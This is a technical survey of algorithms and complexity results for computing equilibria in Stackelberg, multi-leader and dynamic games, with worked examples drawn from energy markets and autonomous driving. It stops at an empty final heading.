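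This form does not need the followers' KKT conditions. A gradient method needs only first derivatives of the followers' costs, whereas EPEC methods and methods that differentiate the followers' response usually need second or higher derivatives. Hori and colleagues allow the followers' costs to be nonconvex, but assume that each player's set of choices is fixed, compact and convex.

Their main result concerns approximate equilibria, in which no leader can gain more than ε. If ρ grows and ε shrinks to zero, any limit of these approximate equilibria is an equilibrium in which the followers satisfy their first-order conditions. If the followers' problems are convex, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

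The penalised game need not be convex, so it may have no equilibrium. It always has a quasi-Nash equilibrium, but this can be misleading. In Pang and Fukushima's example, with a regularisation parameter of 1/4 and ρ = 100, the only quasi-Nash equilibrium has x1 = 0.975 and x2 = 0. As ρ grows, this equilibrium approaches (1, 0), where leader 2 could lower its cost by 1/2 by switching to x2 = 1. Each leader's best response must therefore still be checked at the end. The June 2026 paper contains no numerical tests, so it is unknown how the method compares with the others in practice.

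### When each leader has its own followers

If the leaders can randomise, Pang and Fukushima's example has an equilibrium in which leader 1 chooses 1/2 and leader 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. *When Nash meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) computes mixed equilibria for games in which each follower has only one leader. In these games, leaders affect one another only through their costs, and each leader's cost is linear in the variables of its own Stackelberg game. The followers solve linear or convex quadratic problems with linear constraints.

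Under these assumptions, each leader's permitted choices, together with the followers' responses, form a finite union of polyhedra (sets defined by linear inequalities). The exact algorithm uses the convex hull of this union, the smallest convex set that contains it. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of points the leader can choose. Because the leader's objective is linear, its value at that average equals its expected value when the leader picks among those points at random, with the weights as probabilities. A pure equilibrium over the hulls, which can be found by solving a linear complementarity problem, therefore gives a mixed equilibrium of the original game.

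For example, suppose each of two leaders can choose only 0 or 1. Leader 1 wants to match leader 2 and minimises x1(1 − 2x2), while leader 2 wants to differ and minimises x2(2x1 − 1). The game has no pure equilibrium. The convex hull of each leader's choices is the interval from 0 to 1, and the equilibrium over the hulls is (1/2, 1/2), which means each leader chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

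The algorithm finds a mixed equilibrium or proves that none exists, and an extension does the same for pure equilibria. The number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of complementarity conditions, so Carvalho and colleagues also developed an inner approximation algorithm. It starts with a few polyhedra for each leader and solves the smaller game. If a leader could gain by choosing a point outside its current set, the inner approximation algorithm adds a polyhedron containing that point and solves again.

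Carvalho and colleagues tested the algorithms on models of international energy trade. The leaders are national regulators who trade energy with one another and impose taxes and limits on emissions, and the followers are each country's producers, who compete with one another. The inner approximation was considerably faster than the full algorithm. The producers' costs are strictly convex, so each country's market has a unique equilibrium and the optimistic assumption makes no difference in these tests.

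### Networks with any number of levels

*Mathematical Program Networks* (Laine, 2024) treats all these games as special cases of a network of optimisation problems. Each node is a problem with its own objective, constraints and variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first problem takes the second's response into account. Two nodes without arrows form a Nash game, two nodes joined by one arrow form a Stackelberg game, and two leaders with arrows to the same follower form an EPEC. A chain of three nodes has three levels, and networks can also represent games with repeated stages. Laine excludes networks with cycles, because a best choice has no meaningful definition when two problems must each take the other's response into account.

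A node's solution graph is the set of all points at which the node has no better choice nearby. When a node changes its own variables, it also chooses its descendants' variables, but the resulting point must stay in its children's solution graphs. A point is an equilibrium if it belongs to every node's solution graph.

Laine's algorithm handles quadratic program networks, in which all constraints are linear and each node's cost is quadratic and convex in its own and its descendants' variables. The duopoly does not qualify, because firm 1's cost is not convex in the two outputs together. In a quadratic program network, every solution graph is a finite union of polyhedra, some of which may lack part of their boundary. At the bottom of the network, these pieces correspond to different sets of active constraints. The algorithm then solves each parent's quadratic program on every piece of its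 children's graphs to find the pieces of the parent's graph.

The algorithm builds only the pieces near the current point:

1. Starting with the deepest level, check whether the current point is optimal for every node there.
2. If it is, build the nearby pieces of those nodes' solution graphs and move up one level. A parent must find the point optimal on every nearby piece of its children's graphs.
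3. If a node fails the check, choose a piece on which it can improve, solve a linear complementarity problem for an equilibrium among the nodes at that level, and return to the bottom.
4. Stop when the nodes at the top level accept the point.

In Laine's smallest example, the leader chooses u to minimise (u² + v²)/2, and the follower chooses v ≥ 0 to minimise (v − u)²/2. The follower's solution graph has two pieces, v = 0 for u ≤ 0 and v = u for u ≥ 0. From (u, v) = (−3, 4), the follower moves to v = 0. The leader then minimises its cost on the first piece by moving to u = 0. The two pieces meet at (0, 0), and the leader cannot improve on either, so the algorithm stops.

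The algorithm may cycle, or it may pass through points where too many pieces meet for it to process them all, even if the equilibrium lies on only one piece. Two parents may also select incompatible pieces of the same child's graph, which requires extra bookkeeping. Rounding errors become a problem in large networks.

Laine used the algorithm to study how the order of play affects costs. In the test game, each of four players chooses a point in the plane and wants it to be near a target and in a preferred position relative to each other player's point. Laine compared 47 networks on 50,000 games with random targets and preferred positions. The table gives the average reduction in one player's cost compared with simultaneous play.

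| Network | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Chain of four levels, with the player at the top | 6.24% |
| Chain of four levels, with the player at the bottom | 5.19% |
| The player leads and the other three follow simultaneously | 4.64% |

Simultaneous play was the worst of the 47 networks for the player. Surprisingly, moving last in a chain was better on average than being the only leader of three simultaneous followers. The large number of games makes these results convincing for the test game, but the ranking depends on the costs. In the duopoly without a capacity limit, for example, firm 2 does better under simultaneous play, earning 16 compared with 9 when it follows.

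## Games played over time

A driver merging onto a motorway makes many small decisions, and the other drivers see each one before making their next. A game is dynamic if play continues over several stages like this. Fridovich-Keil defines the game's state as the information needed to describe how it can continue, such as every car's position, speed and heading.

The equilibrium depends on what the players can observe:

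- In **open-loop play**, each player fixes a whole plan at the start and carries it out regardless of what happens.
- In **feedback play**, each player chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives the player's move at each stage as a function of the current state. From every stage onward, the remaining policies must form an equilibrium of the remaining game.

With one player and no disturbances, the best plan and the best policy produce the same moves. The moves usually differ when there are two players, because under feedback play a move now can change what the other player does later.

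### A two-stage game solved both ways

Suppose the state s starts at 1 and both players want to bring it towards 0. At stage 1 they choose u₁ and v₁, and at stage 2 they choose u₂ and v₂:

- the middle state is s₁ = 1 + u₁ + v₁
- the final state is s₂ = s₁ + u₂ + v₂
- player 1 minimises s₁² + s₂² + u₁² + u₂²
- player 2 minimises s₂² + v₁² + v₂².

**Open-loop play.** Each player chooses both moves at once, with the other's two moves fixed. Setting the four derivatives to zero and dividing by 2 gives

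- u₁ + s₁ + s₂ = 0 and u₂ + s₂ = 0
- v₁ + s₂ = 0 and v₂ + s₂ = 0.

Both players' last move is −s₂, so s₂ = s₁/3. Substituting this into the definition of s₁ gives s₁ = 3/8. Player 1's first move is −1/2 and player 2's is −1/8.

**Feedback play.** We first solve the last stage for any s₁. Both players choose −s₁/3, which leaves s₂ = s₁/3. Under these policies, player 1's total cost is 11s₁²/9 + u₁² and player 2's is 2s₁²/9 + v₁². The first-stage optimality conditions are u₁ = −11s₁/9 and v₁ = −2s₁/9, so s₁ = 9/22. Player 1 again starts with −1/2, but player 2 starts with only −1/11.

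Player 2 does less under feedback play because player 1 will react. Under open-loop play, player 2 treats u₂ as fixed, so lowering the middle state by one unit lowers the final state, before player 2's own last move, by one unit. Under feedback play, player 1 responds to each one-unit reduction in the middle state by doing a third of a unit less, so player 2's effort achieves only two-thirds as much.

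In a third version, called feedback Stackelberg play, player 1 moves first at each stage and player 2 sees the move before responding. This lets player 1 leave more of the work to player 2.

| | Open-loop Nash | Feedback Nash | Feedback Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moves (u₁, v₁) | (−0.5, −0.125) | (−0.5, −0.091) | (−0.408, −0.144) |
| Middle state | 0.375 | 0.409 | 0.449 |
| Final state | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.179 |
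| Cost to player 1 | 0.422 | 0.455 | 0.408 |
| Cost to player 2 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.085 |

The difference is larger after an unexpected disturbance. If one raises the middle state to 0.75, the open-loop plans still subtract 0.125 each and leave a final state of 0.5. The feedback Nash policies subtract 0.25 each and leave 0.25.

### Open-loop play as one complementarity problem

An open-loop game is an ordinary Nash game in which each player's choice is a list of numbers, so the usual procedure turns it into a single MCP. In the lane-change game of *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl*, each car's variables are its states and controls at every stage. Equality constraints describe how the car moves from one stage to the next, and inequality constraints limit its controls and keep the cars apart. For a car with four state variables and two controls, a 20-stage plan has 120 variables, not counting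 multipliers.

Although the controls determine the states, including the states as variables means that each stage's conditions involve only that stage and its neighbours. Most entries of the Jacobian are then zero, which a solver can exploit. The collision constraints, and usually the motion of the cars, make the problem nonconvex, so a solution is guaranteed to satisfy only the first-order conditions.

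PATH can solve such an MCP. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) calls PATH the de facto standard but too slow for control at high frequency. ALGAMES, which Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2019), in *ALGAMES*, designed for trajectory games, replaces the complementarity conditions with an augmented Lagrangian:

1. Add terms to the players' Lagrangians that penalise constraint violations.
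2. Take quasi-Newton steps, which use an approximate Jacobian, on all players' first-order conditions together.
3. Adjust the multipliers according to the remaining violations, increase the penalty and repeat.

A car usually solves the game several times a second and carries out only the beginning of each plan. Replanning corrects for disturbances, but it does not turn open-loop play into feedback play. In the two-stage game, player 2 would still start with −1/8, because the first plan assumes that player 1 will not react. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games* says that a generalized Nash equilibrium lets a player anticipate others' reactions, which is true of a feedback equilibrium but not of an open-loop one, where each player treats the others' plans as fixed.

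### Iterated linear-quadratic games

Computing feedback policies for every state is rarely practical. According to *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2019), computing them exactly by solving coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations takes exponential time and memory. For example, three cars with four state variables each have a 12-dimensional state, so a grid with ten points per dimension would contain a trillion states.

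Fridovich-Keil and co-authors therefore look for policies that are valid near a single trajectory. Their method uses the fact that games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs are easy to solve backwards, as in the two-stage example:

1. Simulate the game with the current policies.
2. Around the resulting trajectory, approximate the dynamics by linear functions and the costs by quadratic ones.
3. Solve the approximate game from the last stage to the first to get new policies.
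4. Repeat until the trajectory stops changing.

The two-stage game is already linear-quadratic, so one pass gives the feedback equilibrium with s₁ = 9/22. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) reports that the time per pass grows linearly with the number of stages and cubically with the number of players and the dimension of the state. The method seeks only a stationary solution, which may not be an equilibrium, as Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) point out in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*. The 2019 paper's claim that the method, if it converges, converges to a local equilibrium is therefore too strong for nonconvex games. The standard version also has no constraints beyond the dynamics, so collision avoidance has to be written into the costs.

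### Feedback play with constraints

*The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) allows constraints on both states and controls. At each stage, every player solves a problem whose constraints include all the other players' later policies. Each stage is therefore an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints, nested inside the stage before it.

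The nesting adds one kind of term to the KKT conditions. In the two-stage game, player 2's first-stage condition, divided by 2, becomes

v₁ + s₂ + (−1/3) · s₂ = 0.

The factor −1/3 is the slope of player 1's later policy. The s₂ next to it comes from a new multiplier, ψ, on the constraint that player 1 follow that policy. Without the last term, this would be the open-loop condition.

The conditions use only the slopes of the policies. But finding a policy's slope requires differentiating that stage's conditions, which already contain the slopes of later policies. The calculation therefore involves second derivatives of later policies, then third derivatives of the policies after those, and so on. With 100 stages, the conditions for the first stage would involve derivatives of order 100.

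Laine and colleagues avoid this by dropping every term that contains a second or higher derivative of a later policy. The method recomputes each slope at every new trajectory, but treats it as constant when differentiating an earlier stage's conditions. Near the end of the game this has little effect:

- The slope of the last policy is exact.
- The conditions one stage earlier are also exact, but the slope computed from them is not.
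- The error first enters the equilibrium conditions three stages from the end, and generally grows towards the start of the game.

Laine and colleagues call the result a generalized feedback quasi-Nash equilibrium. The name is easily confused with Pang and Scutari's quasi-Nash equilibrium, which satisfies the exact KKT conditions but may fail the second-order test. The new concept also changes the KKT conditions themselves. Laine and colleagues think its trajectory probably differs considerably from that of the true feedback equilibrium, but they believe that nothing closer is computationally practical.

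If the dynamics and constraints are linear and the costs are quadratic, every policy is piecewise linear, so the dropped terms are zero away from the kinks between pieces. This does not hold for all convex costs, although Laine and colleagues state that it does. For example, a player who minimises (s + u)⁴ + u² has a curved policy.

The algorithm repeatedly solves a linear-quadratic approximation with inequality constraints, guessing which constraints are active and revising the guess. It has no convergence guarantee. It can also reach a stage where the players' moves at that stage alone cannot satisfy a constraint. For example, a car's last steering command changes its heading but not yet its position, so it cannot enforce a required final position. The remedy is to merge that stage with the previous one, so the players commit to both moves at once.

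### Feedback Stackelberg play

*The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* (Li, Sojoudi and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to players who move in a fixed order at every stage. Each player's conditions also include the policies of those who move later in the same stage. The algorithm drops the same higher-order terms but uses an interior-point method instead of guessing which constraints are active.

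The method provably converges if the Jacobian's inverse is bounded and the dropped terms are small enough relative to that bound. The residual then falls by at least a fixed amount per step at first, and later by at least a fixed factor. The limit solves the approximate conditions, but its distance from the exact equilibrium is hard to estimate because the error bound depends on the derivatives that the method avoids computing.

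Li and colleagues also show that replanning is a poor substitute for feedback in Stackelberg games. In one example, a leader using a feedback strategy moves towards the origin and the follower comes after it. Even without any disturbance, a leader who re-solves the open-loop game at every stage stays at its starting position and waits for the follower to approach.

### Kinks in the policies

Laine later objected that both constrained feedback methods assume strict complementarity at every stage, a condition that cannot be established before solving the game. The assumption matters because a policy can have a kink, and therefore no derivative, where a constraint becomes active.

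Li and colleagues use a small problem that shows what can go wrong. A player sees the state s and chooses u ≥ 0 to minimise (u − s)². The best policy is u = 0 for negative s and u = s for positive s, with a kink at s = 0, where both u and its multiplier are zero. An interior-point method with parameter ρ replaces this policy with the smooth curve

u = (s + √(s² + 2ρ))/2.

For ρ = 0.0001, the second derivative of this curve is about 0.0001 at s = 1 but about 35 at s = 0. As ρ shrinks, the value at s = 1 tends to zero and the value at s = 0 grows without limit. Dropping second derivatives is therefore justified only away from the kink.

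An equilibrium may well lie at a kink. For example, a driver may want to get as close to another car as possible without making it brake, and so steer towards the point where the other driver's response changes. Laine's algorithm for mathematical program networks does not need the assumption, but it cannot handle the nonlinear constraints of most driving games.

### Testing curvature during the solve

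For open-loop games, Zhang and Tsiotras add the second-order test to the solver itself. Suppose a player has d variables and t active constraints. Let H be the Hessian of the player's Lagrangian, and let the rows of A be the gradients of the active constraints. The test uses the matrix

K = [H, Aᵀ; A, 0].

If strict complementarity and LICQ hold, the player passes the sufficient second-order test exactly when K has d positive eigenvalues, t negative eigenvalues and no zero eigenvalues. A solver can get these counts from a sparse factorisation of K, without computing the eigenvalues themselves or a basis for the permitted directions.

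The example of the vehicle that must stay outside a disc has two variables and one active constraint, so a point passes the test if K has two positive eigenvalues and one negative. The point (0, 1) fails because its eigenvalues are −6, 2 and −2, while (1, 0) passes with 6, 2 and −2.

When a player fails the test during the search, the solver adds a number ε to every diagonal entry of H to correct the signs. Near (0, 1), an ordinary Newton step from a = 0.01 returns to about a = 0. With ε = 7, the step goes to about 0.07, away from the false solution. A much larger ε is less useful, because with ε = 60 the step reaches only 0.011. Zhang and Tsiotras therefore search for a value close to the smallest one that works.

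They prove that the correction makes false solutions unstable if the players affect each other only weakly. The earlier game with costs x² + 2xy and −y²/2 − 2xy shows that this condition is needed. Player 2's cost is at a maximum at (0, 0), but the corrected step multiplies y by ε/(1 + ε), so the solver still converges there. If the cross terms were xy and −xy, the solver would move away. In either case, at the end the solver repeats the test without the correction and reports whether the solution passes.

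### Driving and racing experiments

The most recent experiments are for open-loop games. Zhang and Tsiotras ran their solver in real time on miniature autonomous race cars. They report that an earlier solver, RD3G, computed 29 plans a second while controlling two race cars, but without the second-order test.

In the two-car lane-change game, *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* solved a batch of games about 100 times faster than PATH. A planner may need to solve many versions of a game when the other car's speed or preferred lane is uncertain. The new solver ran the games in parallel while PATH solved them one at a time, so the result does not show that it would be 100 times faster on a single game. The new solver was also much faster than PATH when run on a graphics processor, but no faster than on an ordinary multi-core processor for games of this size. One reason is that the graphics processor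 has to keep processing games that have already converged or failed.

The same solver can compute how a solution changes with the game's parameters, which is useful for learning a driver's preferences from data. On 20 random lane-change games, its gradients matched numerical estimates with a median relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁹ and a maximum of 0.1%. The gradients are also valid only if the active constraints stay the same.

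ALGAMES is older but has remained competitive for games with a few cars. In 2019 it solved a three-vehicle ramp merge three times faster than a leading method based on dynamic programming. The longer 2021 version of *ALGAMES* reports more than 60 updates a second for a merge onto a crowded highway. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games* notes that ALGAMES scales poorly as players are added.

There is much less evidence on constrained feedback games. Laine and colleagues solved a freeway game with three cars and 100 stages, in which one car changes lanes between a faster car behind and a slower one ahead. In the version where the first car's objective also includes the second car's costs, the solver converged in four main iterations. It took 5.14 in total, presumably seconds, including 4.17 to evaluate functions and derivatives. In two of the four iterations, the search for the active constraints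 began to cycle, and the algorithm accepted the current point and continued. The paper gives no failure rate.

Li and colleagues tested two cars merging into one lane over 20 stages. Their method converged from ten slightly different initial states, even though one car's initial trajectory left the road. They do not report solve times, or how often the method fails from a wider range of initial states.

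They conclude that the solutions are local feedback Stackelberg equilibria because the costs are strongly convex in each player's controls. This does not follow, because the nonconvex collision constraint and the nonlinear dynamics also affect the second-order test, just as the disc affects it for the vehicle at (0, 1).

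## Existence, number and worst-case difficulty of equilibria

When a solver finds no equilibrium, either the game has none or the solver has missed one. For some kinds of game, a theorem guarantees in advance that an equilibrium exists.

### When an equilibrium must exist

Rosen's 1965 theorem covers players who share their constraints. Such a game has an equilibrium if

- the permitted combinations form a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set S
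- each player's cost is continuous, and convex in that player's own choice.

The proof maps each combination x to the set of combinations z in S that minimise Σᵢ fᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ). This set is convex because the costs are convex. Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some x is one of its own minimisers. No player can gain by moving alone from this x, because that would lower a sum that is already minimal. This x is also a variational equilibrium.

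In Debreu's 1952 theorem, each player can have a different permitted set, which may depend on the others' choices. These sets must always be nonempty and convex, and vary continuously. The channel game violates the nonemptiness condition when only player 2 is responsible for the constraint and player 1 wants 2 units, because player 1 can leave player 2 with no permitted choice. If both players must respect the constraint and neither choice can be negative, Rosen's theorem applies.

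An optimistic Stackelberg game has a solution, even without convexity, if the costs are continuous, the choices are bounded, and the follower's permitted set is closed, never empty and varies continuously with the leader's choice. Under these conditions, the pairs of a leader's choice and a best response form a closed and bounded set, so the leader's cost has a minimum on it. This argument does not cover the pessimistic version, which may have no solution, as in the toll road example. For games with linear costs and constraints, Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level*, note that the optimistic problem has a solution whenever it is feasible and the leader's cost has a lower bound, even if the choices are unbounded.

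### Rosen's uniqueness condition

Give each player a positive weight rᵢ, and let Φ(x) list the players' gradients, each multiplied by that player's weight. Rosen's condition is that, for some choice of weights,

(x − x′) · (Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) > 0 for every two different permitted combinations x and x′.

If the players do not restrict one another's choices, a convex game that meets this condition has exactly one equilibrium. If x and x′ were two different equilibria, the variational inequality would give Φ(x) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0 and Φ(x′) · (x − x′) ≥ 0, and adding these would contradict the condition.

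A sufficient condition for uniqueness is that the Jacobian of Φ plus its transpose is positive definite everywhere. In the duopoly, the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 1 and 3, so the Nash equilibrium is unique whatever firm 2's capacity. Whether the condition holds can depend on the players' weights. If player 1 minimises x² + 5xy and player 2 minimises y², it fails with equal weights but holds if player 2's weight is four times player 1's.

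With shared constraints, the condition guarantees a unique variational equilibrium for the given weights, but other equilibria can exist. The channel game satisfies the condition for all weights, yet its equilibria fill a line segment.

### A game with no local equilibrium

Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between −1 and 1. Player 1 minimises (x − y)² and player 2 maximises it. Player 1's problem is convex, and its only solution is x = y. But when x = y, player 2 gains from any change in y, however small, so the game has no local Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the same function on [0, 1] as an example of a min-max problem with no solution.

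The complementarity problem, however, has infinitely many solutions. Both players' slopes are zero wherever x = y, so every such point satisfies the joint KKT conditions with all multipliers zero. All of these points fail the second-order test.

First-order solutions exist in every smooth game whose permitted set K is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex. The proof uses a map that starts from any point in K, moves every player a step down the gradient of their own cost, and then moves the result to the nearest point in K. This map is continuous and its output is always in K, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some point unchanged, and that point solves the variational inequality. The proof doesn't require the costs to be convex.

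An existence proof for true equilibria has to work with best responses, which can jump. Player 2's best response is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. At x = 0 both are best responses but nothing between them is, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

If player 2 can randomise, the game has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability. The Stackelberg equilibria depend on who commits first. If player 2 commits first, player 1 copies the choice, and every point with x = y is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If player 1 commits first, player 1's best choice is x = 0.

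Daskalakis and colleagues call a point in a zero-sum game an approximate local equilibrium if neither player can gain as much as ε by moving a distance of at most δ. They show that such points always exist if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. Here L = 4, so for ε = 0.01 the limit is about 0.07. At (0, 0), a move of 0.07 gains player 2 only 0.0049. Checking for equilibria with a tolerance can therefore fail to detect that the game has none.

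### Several equilibria

Even a convex game can have several equilibria. Take the earlier game in which player 1 minimises x²/2 + xy and player 2 minimises y²/2 + 2xy. If both choices must lie between −1 and 1, it has two equilibria besides (0, 0):

| Equilibrium (x, y) | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1/2 | −3/2 |
| (1, −1) | −1/2 | −3/2 |

If the players take turns choosing best responses, they end at (−1, 1) when starting from y = 0.1 and at (1, −1) when starting from y = −0.1. A solver that starts at (0, 0) stops immediately because the conditions already hold there, although both players would prefer either of the other equilibria. The computed equilibrium therefore depends on the starting point and the algorithm, not only on the game.

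In this example, one can list every equilibrium by checking the nine combinations in which each choice is at its lower bound, at its upper bound or in between. Larger games soon have too many combinations to check individually. For linear-quadratic games, each combination gives linear equations and inequalities, so a complete search can describe whole segments of equilibria as well as isolated ones. For nonlinear games, a single combination can have several solutions, so checking the combinations is not enough. The quartic game, for example, has three solutions even without constraints.

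One could instead look for the best equilibrium by some measure, such as total cost, with the joint KKT conditions as constraints. This turns the complementarity problem into an MPCC and makes it harder. Carvalho and colleagues cite a 1989 result of Gilboa and Zemel that it is NP-complete to decide whether a finite game has a second equilibrium, or one that gives a player more than a stated payoff.

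### The classes P and NP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can decide. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which means that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

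### Finding a solution that must exist

Even when a theorem guarantees that a solution exists, finding one may be hard. The class PPAD describes this situation. It contains the search problems that reduce in polynomial time to the following one. A directed graph consists of separate paths and cycles, and two short programs give the nodes before and after any node. One end of a path is known, and the task is to find another end.

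Another end must exist, and following the path leads to it, but if the nodes have N-bit labels, the path can have almost 2ᴺ nodes. The Lemke-Howson algorithm follows such a path through a two-player matrix game. If there are no ties, every end except the artificial starting point is an equilibrium. Ends come in pairs, so the number of equilibria is odd, as in the game of the two colleagues, which has three.

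PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any of them. All three problems below are PPAD-complete.

| Problem | Given | Find |
|---|---|---|
| Linear variational inequality | A square matrix D and a vector c with entries between −1 and 1, and ε > 0 | z in [0, 1]ᵐ with (Dz + c) · (z′ − z) ≥ −ε for every z′ in [0, 1]ᵐ |
| Concave game | Programs for the players' payoffs, each concave in the player's own choice; a convex set S; a bound on how fast payoffs change; tolerances ε and η | A point within η of S where no player can gain more than ε by moving alone to a point at least η inside S |
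| Smooth zero-sum game | Programs for a function f(x, y) on [0, 1]ᵈ × [0, 1]ᵈ and its gradient; bounds on f, its slope and how fast the slope changes; ε > 0 | (x, y) with (∂f/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) ≤ ε and −(∂f/∂yᵢ)(yᵢ′ − yᵢ) ≤ ε for every i and all xᵢ′, yᵢ′ in [0, 1] |

The first problem, a linear MCP with finite bounds, stays PPAD-complete when the tolerance on each component is a fixed constant, according to a proof cited in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026). *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) extends PPAD-completeness to approximate nonlinear and quasi-variational inequalities, and also covers the convex models that Pang and Fukushima proposed for games with several leaders.

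Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, formulate the second problem. In their version, evidence that the input breaks the assumptions, for example that a payoff is not concave, also counts as a solution. The problem is still hard when the payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of low degree and the only constraints are fixed limits on each choice, even though each player then always has exactly one best response. Convexity therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it can be found quickly.

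These results concern approximate equilibria because some three-player games have only irrational equilibria, which a computer cannot write as fractions (Samieefar, 2025, *Hardness and Totality of Problems Related to Nash Equilibrium*). Finding exact equilibria belongs to a different class, FIXP, which covers exact fixed points of functions built from basic arithmetic.

The third problem shows how games differ from ordinary minimisation. For a single smooth, bounded function, the counterpart of an approximate local equilibrium is a point where no move of length at most δ lowers the function by ε or more. Daskalakis and colleagues show that, for δ below the same limit as before, gradient descent finds such a point in a number of steps at most proportional to 1/ε. Every step lowers the function, so the method cannot cycle. In a zero-sum game, however, one player's progress can undo the other's.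 If f is convex in the minimising player's variables and concave in the maximising player's, simple gradient-based methods still find an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that, without that structure, the problem is PPAD-complete when joint constraints link the players' choices. They also proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that in this setting any method that only evaluates f and its gradient can need exponentially many evaluations. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that the problem remains hard when each player has separate constraints, which had been an open question.

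### Checking minima and solving Stackelberg games

Under standard assumptions, the problems in the next table are even harder. Here, a linear Stackelberg problem means an optimistic one in which both players have linear costs and constraints.

| Given | Question or task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A symmetric matrix Q | Is z = 0 a local minimum of z · Qz over z ≥ 0? | NP-hard |
| A linear Stackelberg problem and a number t | Can the leader's cost be t or less? | NP-complete |
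| A linear Stackelberg problem and a feasible point | Is the point a local solution? | NP-hard |
| A linear Stackelberg problem with n variables | Find a leader's choice within distance cⁿ of a local solution, for a fixed c > 0 | NP-hard |

Checking whether a point is a local Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even with one player, as a 1987 result by Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi implies. The difficulty comes from biactive constraints, since every constraint in z ≥ 0 is active at zero with a zero multiplier. Deciding whether a nonconvex zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium is also NP-hard. Daskalakis and colleagues prove this even for approximate equilibria, in which each player may still gain up to a fixed amount by deviating.

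A small example shows why linear Stackelberg problems are NP-hard. The leader chooses x between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest v with v ≤ x and v ≤ 1 − x. If the leader must keep v at zero, x has to be 0 or 1. A linear follower can turn a continuous choice into a yes-or-no choice this way, and linear problems with many yes-or-no choices are NP-hard. Robert Jeroslow first proved the hardness of linear Stackelberg problems in 1985. They stay hard when the two players have exactly opposite objectives, according to *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2025).

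Buchheim (2023) proved in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* that the second problem belongs to NP. The paper also shows how to compute in polynomial time valid values of the constant M for the mixed-integer form. But these values can be enormous, and checking whether a given smaller value is valid is NP-hard.

*Descent Approaches for Quadratic Bilevel Programming* (Vicente, Savard and Júdice, 1992) gives the third result. That result left open whether finding a local solution is hard, because an algorithm might find one that is easy to recognise. *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization* (Prokopyev and Ralphs, 2024) settled this with the fourth result. For c = 2 and 100 variables, the permitted distance is about 10³⁰, so even a very poor approximation is hard to find.

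The picture changes when the leader has only one variable, between 0 and 1. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that finding the global solution is still NP-hard. In their construction, the follower reads n yes-or-no choices from the base-3 digits of the leader's number. As that number moves from 0 to 1, the follower's response runs through all 2ⁿ combinations. A local solution, however, takes only polynomial time:

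1. If either end of the interval is a local minimum, stop.
2. Otherwise, the leader's cost falls at the left end and rises at the right end, so there is a local minimum in between.
3. Compute the slopes at the midpoint, keep a half where the same is true, and repeat.

Sugishita and Carvalho also note that the global problem can be solved in polynomial time if either the number of follower variables or the number of follower constraints is fixed.

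*Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) cites a proof that finding the pessimistic solution is NP-hard even when the optimistic solution is known.

### Adding levels

The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with NP. For a problem in level 2, called Σ₂ᵖ, every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to NP questions. Level 3 is defined the same way, but with instant answers to level 2 questions, and so on.

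Jeroslow proved that each extra round of play raises the difficulty by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if everything is linear. In Laine's statement of the result, linear problems with L + 1 rounds are at least as hard as level L of the hierarchy. The question is again whether the player who moves first can achieve a cost of t or less. This problem is NP-hard with two rounds and Σ₂ᵖ-hard with three.

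Competition between leaders can add as much difficulty as an extra level of decision-making. For two leaders, each with its own linear follower, Carvalho and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if all choices are bounded. With bounded choices, a mixed-strategy equilibrium always exists.

### What worst-case hardness means in practice

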